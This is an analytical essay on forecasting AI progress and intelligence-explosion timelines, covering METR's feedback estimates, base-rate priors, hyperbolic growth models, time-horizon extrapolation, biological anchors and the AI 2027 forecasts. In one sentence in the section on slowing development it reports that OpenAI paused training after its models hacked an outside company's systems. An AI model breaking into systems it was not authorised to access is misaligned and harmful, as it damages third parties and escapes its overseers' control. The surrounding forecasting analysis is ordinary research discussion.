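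Economists have a similar dispute about the whole economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that explosive growth is possible even if doubling all the inputs that investment can increase, including machines and AI workers, raises output by only about 60% before counting the effect of new ideas. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects in *The Limits to Explosive Growth* that the figure depends on new ideas fully making up for these diminishing returns, which it considers a very large assumption.

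In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) points out another limit, which is how long each pass through the feedback loop takes. A curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time approaches zero. In the example with an exponent of 1.2, the eleventh doubling takes three months. If each doubling requires a new model and nobody can train one in less than three months, growth stops accelerating there and continues at four doublings per year, or a factor of sixteen.

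Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity. A quantity might go from 10 to 100 in one period, to 10,000 in the next and to 100,000,000 in the one after, with the exponent doubling each time. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, because some limit would take over first. He points out that when A stands for efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. AI researchers could use that labour to work on intelligence too, so he considers the model something of a lower bound.

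### What happened in 2026

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors tried to estimate whether AI progress is already in "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as acceleration without any increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity.

Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises with extra research effort, which they put at 1;
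- how much research effort rises with more capable AI, which nobody has measured well;
- how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5.

The product has to exceed 1, so the unknown number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

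To estimate the actual gain, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the feedback falls short of the threshold. The economists think fourfold is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

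These numbers are too rough to rule out self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that estimate in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. The average could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain per point over those points would be above 15%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The economists conclude that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

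Much of the evidence for strong feedback comes from AI companies' reports about themselves. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart of OpenAI's spending on coding agents, and Cunningham and colleagues collected several other figures.

| What the company reported about itself | Figure | Company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | about 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic | Cunningham and colleagues |
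| How often the model beat human researchers at research decisions | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Share of research computing used for internal coding agents | up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 | OpenAI | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher | from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August 2026 | OpenAI | Willison |

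Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, and people can use a tool far more without making discoveries much faster. The number of lines of code can also rise because the code is wordier. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

The same applies to Anthropic's index, in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which counts as "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic built the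 index by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages.

Even a large rise in this index might speed up research only modestly. If Claude had finished that 26% of the work instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the speed of the whole. The Next Web reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

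METR ran a test outside the companies using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. As The Decoder reports, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The models found some cheap improvements, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work kept producing gains for longer.

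*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to reach the high ones. A better robot would reach higher, so the limit found in the test applies to the models of early 2026 and may not be permanent. The test also covered only one kind of research, on a project that skilled people had already spent years improving.

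The feedback could also be strong in only part of AI research. AI is most useful for tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making a program run faster. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and then progress stops until AI can improve the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts like this. They also think AI might accelerate at mathematics and coding while improving much more slowly at messier work.

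The writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads the scores on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. In the same month, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a more worried assessment. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). The two views are compatible, because Naam describes present results and the researchers describe what would follow if a trend continued, but neither establishes that λ + φ is above 1.

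### Whether something will intervene

Chalmers's definition of a defeater limits how far a defender of his argument can use the condition "absent defeaters" to explain away failures. A defeater is something that stops machines from using an ability they have. If each generation were unable to produce a much better one, the third premise would be false, and calling diminishing returns a defeater would not save it.

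The exception covers many possible obstacles. A nuclear war could destroy the chip factories, people or the machines themselves might not want to continue, or governments might forbid it. Local opposition has already stopped some construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

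Whether to slow AI development deliberately has also become a practical question. In September, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked an outside company's systems, and that the heads of several AI companies had urged a slower pace. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Anthropic has proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing development, with checks on compliance, because one company stopping alone would mainly change who was in the lead.

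A ten-year pause would hardly affect Chalmers's conclusion, which allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, but it would invalidate a forecast that put the explosion in 2030.

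## Forecasting from base rates and growth curves

Nobody has measured the feedback from AI research well enough to calculate a date from it. Some forecasters therefore ignore how AI works and either count how long people have tried to build such a machine without success or extend a past growth curve. This is an outside view, a forecast based on how often or how fast similar things have happened before. The economist Roodman, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), writes that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people predict more accurately when they add an outside view to their detailed knowledge of a case.

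### Counting years of failure

The simplest outside view comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone could be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it rose on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed daily chance of rising and that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80% after three sunrises and 99% after a hundred.

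A forecaster can apply the same rule to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial that has failed so far. After N failures, the next year fails with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2), the year after that with probability (N + 2)/(N + 3), and so on. When she multiplies n of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, leaving (N + 1)/(N + n + 1). The chance of success within n years is the remainder:

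n / (N + n + 1)

AI became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If a forecaster counts from then, 70 years have passed without AGI by 2026, and the chance of AGI within the next 20 years is 20/91, or 22%. But she could also count from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and drew the field towards the methods it still uses. That leaves only 14 years without AGI, and the chance rises to 20/35, or 57%.

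The rule gives a 50% chance when n equals N + 1, so its median date is always about as far in the future as the start date is in the past. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2012 changes the median from 2097 to 2041, although nothing about AI differs between the two calculations.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that Laplace's rule makes early success look too likely. Before any research has happened, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Anyone who had applied it at Dartmouth would have expected AGI almost at once, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99%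 if it lasts a month.

Davidson repairs the rule by replacing the initial 50% with a lower chance, 1/X. In the version he prefers, the chance for the coming year falls to 1/(X + N) after N years of failure, and the chance of success within the next n years is n/(X + N + n − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. The table applies the repaired rule to the 20 years after 2026.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2046, counting from 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2046, counting from 2012 |
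|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 22% | 57% |
| 1/50 | 14% | 24% |
| 1/100 | 11% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.8% | 1.9% |

If the initial chance of success is low, the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. For the same reason, Davidson argues that the lack of success so far is not strong evidence against AGI in the near future. But the forecaster has to choose the initial chance, and that choice changes the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

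### Which past cases resemble AGI

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose X. These are sets of past cases whose frequencies might carry over to AGI. He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successful efforts in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list excludes failures, it overstates the chance of success, so he derives both an optimistic estimate of 1/50 and a conservative one of 1/300.

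Famous unsolved problems in mathematics are much better documented, and about one in 170 gets solved in any given year of research. But Davidson considers this the least informative of his classes, because proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. Another class consists of technologies that transformed work and society. If history contains two of them, as he assumes, the initial chance for AGI should be below 1/130. This class has hardly any members, and possibly none with an impact as large as AGI's would be.

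The fourth class is a check on the method. Scientists are now trying to build many transformative technologies, and if each had a high chance of success every year, we should expect frequent breakthroughs. One commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online summary of Davidson's work, pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson uses this kind of argument to keep the initial chance below 1/100, though he places little weight on the exact number.

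He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. Counting calendar years from 1956, he got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, where AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

People have arguably been trying to automate their work since society began. If the count starts in 5000 BC, the chance by 2036 falls to 0.22%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a year today. When Davidson weighted each year by the world's population, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 168 modern years, and the chance rose to 2.9%.

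If progress depends more on research labour than on time passed, a decade with many researchers should count for more than a decade with few. Davidson expected the number of researchers and the computing power used for AI to keep growing fast, so a large share of all the effort ever made would fall in the years just ahead. Measuring trials by research labour raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and measuring them by computing power raised it to 15%.

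His final estimate combines these versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036. He acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the framework, rejected the approach altogether. He didn't think that a "first trial" of building AGI could be clearly defined, let alone given a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. This is a fair criticism of picturing research as a yearly roll of the dice. Davidson replies that the picture isn't essential. The numbers also describe a spread of belief about how much total effort AGI will take, with a long tail for the possibility that it takes a very long time, and someone can hold those beliefs without treating each year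 of research as a separate random trial.

A more serious limitation is that the method counts only success and failure, so a year in which the best program could barely hold a conversation counts as much as one in which it wrote most of a company's code. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term estimates too high, since the systems of the time were far from AGI. In 2026 it could make them too low. He intended the figure as a starting point to adjust using other evidence, and much more evidence is now available.

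### A curve that reaches infinity

Growth curves show how fast something is changing, which is part of the information that a count of failures leaves out. One kind of growth curve also has a mathematical singularity.

If every person has, on average, the same number of surviving children, population grows exponentially. But people also copy one another's inventions, so a larger population might produce more ideas for everyone and grow faster. In the simplest version, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population N:

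dN/dt = kN²

Dividing by N² and integrating gives 1/N = k(T − t), where the starting population fixes the date T. Turning this upside down gives the population:

N = 1 / (k(T − t))

This is hyperbolic growth. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity. If T is 100 years away, the population doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. (The equation is the one for AI research in the previous section, with λ + φ equal to 2.)

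Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this idea to the human population. They were on the staff of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, and their argument was that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so that numbers help them instead of hurting them. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve with an adjustable exponent:

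N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The fitted exponent is almost exactly 1, as in the simple equation. The curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7%. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way, which left room to choose the exact day. According to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article from the university's alumni association, the formula was tongue-in-cheek and the date was von Foerster's birthday.

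The next table compares the curve with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Annual growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% |

By the predicted Friday, there were about 8.3 billion people.

The forecast looked good for a surprisingly long time. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the curve. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and in 1994 it was about half the 3% a year that the curve required. A population ahead of the curve can stay ahead for decades after its growth slows, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed the change.

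Larger populations did produce more ideas, and those ideas did raise output, but the link between prosperity and births failed because people who became richer and better educated chose to have fewer children. Even if they hadn't, population growth could not have kept up with the curve for biological reasons. In 2020 the curve required the population to double in about three and a half years. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of humanity, so each would have had to bear about four children in that time.

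Von Foerster and his colleagues knew that the growth could not continue indefinitely. Their paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two millennia, and they called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by reducing the average family to just above two children. The worldwide average has since fallen close to that level without such a mechanism.

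The margin of five and a half years measured how precisely the data fixed the end of the curve, but it did not account for the chance that population would stop following the curve. The paper also made its prediction sound modest by noting that it extended the data by only 4%, or 68 years beyond the previous 1,958. On the curve, population doubled about five times in those 1,958 years and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 68.

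### Growth in world output

Population stopped following the curve, but output might still follow it, because richer people can invest in machines and research instead of having larger families. Two economists extrapolated from the history of world output and got quite different kinds of forecast.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that economic growth accelerates in jumps. In his preferred model, revised in 2000, the economy has had three modes of steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and its doubling time under industry is approaching 6.3 years. The growth rate rose about 250-fold with the shift to farming and about 140-fold with the shift to industry. If the next mode brings a similar jump, output will double every one to two weeks.

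The date is much less certain. Hanson first assumed that each mode lasts until it has multiplied output by a similar amount. Based on the precedent of hunting or farming, the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996. When he instead counted how many times each mode had doubled while dominant, the same two precedents gave 2067 and 2075. He added a third precedent, the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which gave 2120, though brain size isn't a form of economic output.

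Hanson's own test shows the same weakness. Using only data up to 1900, his preferred model forecast that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. The model's main error was placing the industrial transition about 40 years later than the full data indicate. A simpler model, a sum of four exponential curves, forecast 35-fold growth, but it gives a far wider range for the next doubling time, from under three weeks to four years.

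Hanson's confidence also varied between versions. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he calls the regularity remarkable and expects a new mode within about seventy years. In the abstract of a later revision, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one within a century. The weaker wording seems right, because the pattern is based on only two transitions between economic modes. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most people who heard it will be dead before anyone can check it.

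Roodman added chance to the smooth curve. In his model, the growth rate of world output rises with the size of output, and random shocks push it up or down at every moment. An epidemic, for example, might delay an invention by centuries. He fitted the model to estimates of output since 10,000 BCE and found that, on average, each doubling of output multiplied the growth rate by about 1.46. He then simulated thousands of possible futures from 2019 onwards. The median year in which output reached infinity was 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

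Other choices of data gave medians of 2041 and 2060. Changing the ancient figures, some of which could be wrong by a factor of two or more, moved the date by only a few years. Recent data mattered much more. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so including the next 19 years of ordinary growth made it 16 years later. Using another historian's estimates up to 2000 gave a median of 2022.

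In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the model is exactly right, and he gives good reasons to doubt it. Since 1960, actual output has moved closer to the bottom of the range his model predicted. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 without the large rise in the growth rate that the fitted pattern implies. When he applied the same model to output per person, it became infinite before 6600 BCE in the typical simulated history.

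He also does not expect infinite output. Following the geophysicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, he treats a singularity in a model as a sign that the model omits a factor that has become important, such as the limit on the energy reaching the Earth. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output rises sharply and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and considers AI the most plausible cause of a great acceleration. The data support this much weaker claim better than they support a date of 2047.

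Earlier forecasters would have had the same trouble with dates. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, fits a similar curve and shows that the date when it reaches infinity depends on which years of data are used. Growth in the first five centuries CE puts that date somewhere between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 puts it around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 puts it in the late twentieth century.

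Recent growth may have been slower than exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity rises by similar amounts rather than similar percentages. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If that pattern continued, productivity growth would slow in percentage terms. For example, a rise from 100 to 102 is 2%, but a rise from 102 to 104 is slightly less. Productivity is only one part of output, however, so this doesn't directly contradict a curve that also includes population and capital.

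In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) asked what the economy should look like today if computers were about to make growth explode, rather than extending one long curve. The answer depends crucially on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it can replace nearly all of them, it takes over more of the economy as it gets cheaper, and the whole economy eventually grows as fast as computing does. If it can't, Amdahl's law applies, and the parts that still need people or scarce materials limit overall growth.

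If a singularity were approaching, productivity should be accelerating and a rising share of income should be going to the owners of capital instead of workers. Nordhaus tested for these and other signs, and most of the tests failed. Capital's share was rising, but at its recent pace it would have needed roughly a century to reach the level his theory requires. He concluded that the singularity was not near. He first circulated the paper in 2015, so its data come from before the spread of large language models. The tests still make sense, and anyone can repeat them with new data, but they would give little warning of a technology that had not yet spread through the economy.

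### Extending METR's time horizon

Data on AI performance cover a much shorter period than data on world output, but they measure something closer to AGI. METR publishes the best-known trend in AI performance. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

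METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 is roughly a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, the horizon would reach a month in about 300 days, in January 2027. If each takes 196 days, it would reach a month in about 665 days, in January 2028.

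Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. But an AI with a 50% time horizon of 167 hours would still fail half of the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

The starting point and the speed are also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the entire extrapolation lies in a range those tasks can't measure well. The true starting value may be higher than 16 hours, which would bring both dates forward. But METR corrected its method in March, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so its earlier 89-day estimate may be somewhat too fast.

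J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) studied how quickly errors like these accumulate in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* They collected past costs for 53 technologies, repeatedly pretended not to know what happened after a given year, and compared the forecast with the result. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a steady trend with a random shock each year. A forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, then has an error with variance

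K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel one another. The second comes from misjudging the trend itself, and that error adds up every year without cancelling. In the short run the typical error therefore grows like the square root of the forecast's length, and in the long run it grows in proportion to the length.

Suppose a capability doubles every six months, a typical yearly shock is half a doubling, and forecasters have six years of data. These numbers are illustrative, but the doubling time and span of data are similar to those in METR's series.

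| Length of forecast | Typical error in doublings | Error as a factor | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9 months |
| 10 years | 2.6 | 6 | 15 months |
| 20 years | 4.7 | 25 | 28 months |

The errors in the last column look small for such long forecasts, but real errors are larger than this simple version of the formula implies, because successive shocks tend to be correlated, as Farmer and Lafond found. More importantly, the formula assumes that the same trend continues. A forecaster applying it to world population in 1960 would not have foreseen that families were about to shrink.

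The trend in METR's series is disputed. Over five years, doubling every 196 days would take the horizon from 16 hours to about five years of one person's work, while doubling every 89 days would take it to about 12,000 years. METR could not time a person on a task that long.

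## Models of AI progress that produce a date

Causal models are meant to explain why a trend in AI progress should continue, which a trend line alone does not do. Modellers split progress into inputs such as money, chips and research, project each one, and calculate when their combined effect will cross a threshold that stands for the milestone. Since most inputs are uncertain, they usually draw each one from a range of plausible values and repeat the calculation thousands of times. The share of runs that have crossed the threshold by a given year is the model's probability of reaching the milestone by that year.

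### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and then estimated when someone could afford it.

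For the first step, Cotra compared AI with several biological quantities, her "anchors". A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person of about thirty has lived for a billion seconds, so learning to be an adult takes around 10²⁴ operations. All the animal brains in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. The computing needed to train it depends heavily on how long it must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback takes a moment when the task is guessing the next word of a text, but might take months when the task is running a company. If feedback takes a thousand times longer, training needs about a thousand times more computing.

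Next she projected three trends: chips get cheaper, algorithms need less computing for the same result, and companies spend more on their largest training run. This simplified version uses round numbers similar to hers. In 2020 a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations. The price of computing halves every two and a half years, and so does the amount of computing that algorithms need for the same result. Spending on the largest run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until 2041, when it levels off at about $250 billion, roughly 1% of American output.

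By 2025, the billion dollars buys the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms. This amount then doubles 1.3 times a year until 2041 and 0.8 times a year afterwards.

| Computing needed, with 2020 algorithms | Weight on this requirement | Approximate year it becomes affordable | Chance by that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ operations | 10% | 2032 | 10% |
| 10³³ operations | 25% | 2040 | 35% |
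| 10³⁶ operations | 30% | 2052 | 65% |
| 10⁴¹ operations | 20% | 2072 | 85% |
| more than any of these | 15% | – | – |

The weights here are invented. With her own, Cotra got a median of about 2050.

Because this kind of model assumes exponential growth, even a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than eight years while spending is still growing. Without the spending cap, the date in the third row would be 2047.

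Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that knowing how much computing a brain uses is little help in estimating how much a completely different design needs. The smallest anchor has already turned out to be too low, at least in its raw form. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and did not change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had expected that anchor to be too low and gave it a weight of only 5%. The weakness of the method is that somebody has to choose these weights, and no measurement determines them.

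In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Progress had been faster than she expected, and she had become more willing to believe that training on tasks with quick feedback would be enough to produce it. She had also adopted an easier milestone, AI that could automate AI research, because she expected the other capabilities to follow soon afterwards. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from the change of milestone rather than from new evidence about AI.

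### AI that speeds up its own development

Cotra's original model put research progress on a fixed schedule, as if AI would not help with research until it was transformative. Davidson removed that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

Davidson divided cognitive work into tasks and assumed that AI can take over more of them as its "effective compute" (the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) rises. Automating tasks raises output and speeds up research on chips and software, which raises effective compute further. The model therefore produces the length of the takeoff as well as a date. He measured the takeoff from the point when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could perform all of them.

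The date of full automation depends most on the training requirement, while the length of the takeoff depends most on the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation. Davidson's central estimate for the gap was a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If automation raises that growth to a hundredfold a year after the first factor of 100, it lasts three. Davidson's median was about three years, and he gave a roughly one in four chance that the takeoff would last less than a year.

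Nobody can measure the gap until AI has crossed it, so the estimate has to come from analogies. Amdahl's law applies here too, so the result also depends on how far automated tasks can make up for those that still need people.

### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. In its scenario, a "superhuman coder", which does the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027. The story's stated goal is predictive accuracy. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published it.

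Two models accompanied the scenario. One extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other started from the date when AI would master a set of research tasks and added time to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the two gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

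In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He mainly criticised the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, which the modellers had given a large weight. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

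On such a curve, AI's current ability has little effect on the forecast. Starting from tasks of 15 minutes, the horizon reaches a month of work in 28 months. Starting from tasks of about one second, it takes 39 months, so a thousandfold error in current ability shifts the date by less than a year. With constant doublings, the same two starting points give 42 and 87 months. Titotal also showed that several curves fit METR's past data about equally well and then diverge widely, so the data could not justify choosing the steep one.

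The modellers gave two arguments for it. An AI that matches skilled people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if AI ever reaches that level, the curve must bend upwards at some point. They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Both arguments are plausible, but neither determines the 10% figure or whether the curve bends at tasks that take a day or a decade.

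Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. His median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. A year later the AI Futures Project conceded the central point, calling it a huge weakness that people strongly disagree about how steep the curve is, which makes their forecasts differ vastly.

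### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The project replaced both models with a single one, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced in December of that year. It follows AI through a series of milestones that news reports often confuse:

- An automated coder (AC) is good enough at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
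- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project treats this as AGI.
- Superintelligence, in the sense defined at the start, comes last.

The simulation moves forward in small steps. At each step, AI and human programmers write code that lets researchers run more experiments. The experiments make algorithms more efficient, which, together with new chips, makes the next AI better at coding and research. The first milestone, an automated coder, arrives on the date when effective compute reaches the level the modeller has set for it.

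After that point, coding no longer limits progress, which depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The rate at which AI acquires this skill is by far the most important setting for what follows. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland said he had set this rate at 2.1 and Kokotajlo at 3.0. Changing only this setting in Kokotajlo's version, from 3.0 to 2.1, lengthens the path from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

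The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in large part because it included a smaller speedup of AI research from AI itself before then.

### One forecaster's revisions

Kokotajlo has an unusually long record of forecasts. His median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, as best the project can reconstruct from his Metaculus answers. By November 2020 he gave even odds to a "point of no return" by 2030. For the next five years his median stayed between 2027 and 2030, so the event came closer mainly because time passed.

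The next table gives his dates since the start of 2025, mostly from the project's own accounts.

| Date of the forecast | Automated coder | AGI (TED-AI) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | 2027 in the scenario (a most likely year, not a median) | 2028 | the argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | – | end of 2029 | a discussion with Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster |
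| January 2026 | late 2029 | December 2030 | progress slower than in the scenario; the new model |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | about mid-2029 | faster growth in time horizons; better coding agents |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier than in April | late 2028 | new ways of estimating the date of an automated coder |

Many journalists interpreted January's dates as a large delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with "the early 2030s" for autonomous coding and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project complained that such articles compared an old estimate of the most likely year with a new model's output, and mistook the website's default settings, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved two to three years later, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

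Three months later, he made his date for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two changed settings. He now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and he required an automated coder to complete one-year tasks instead of three-year tasks with 80% success.

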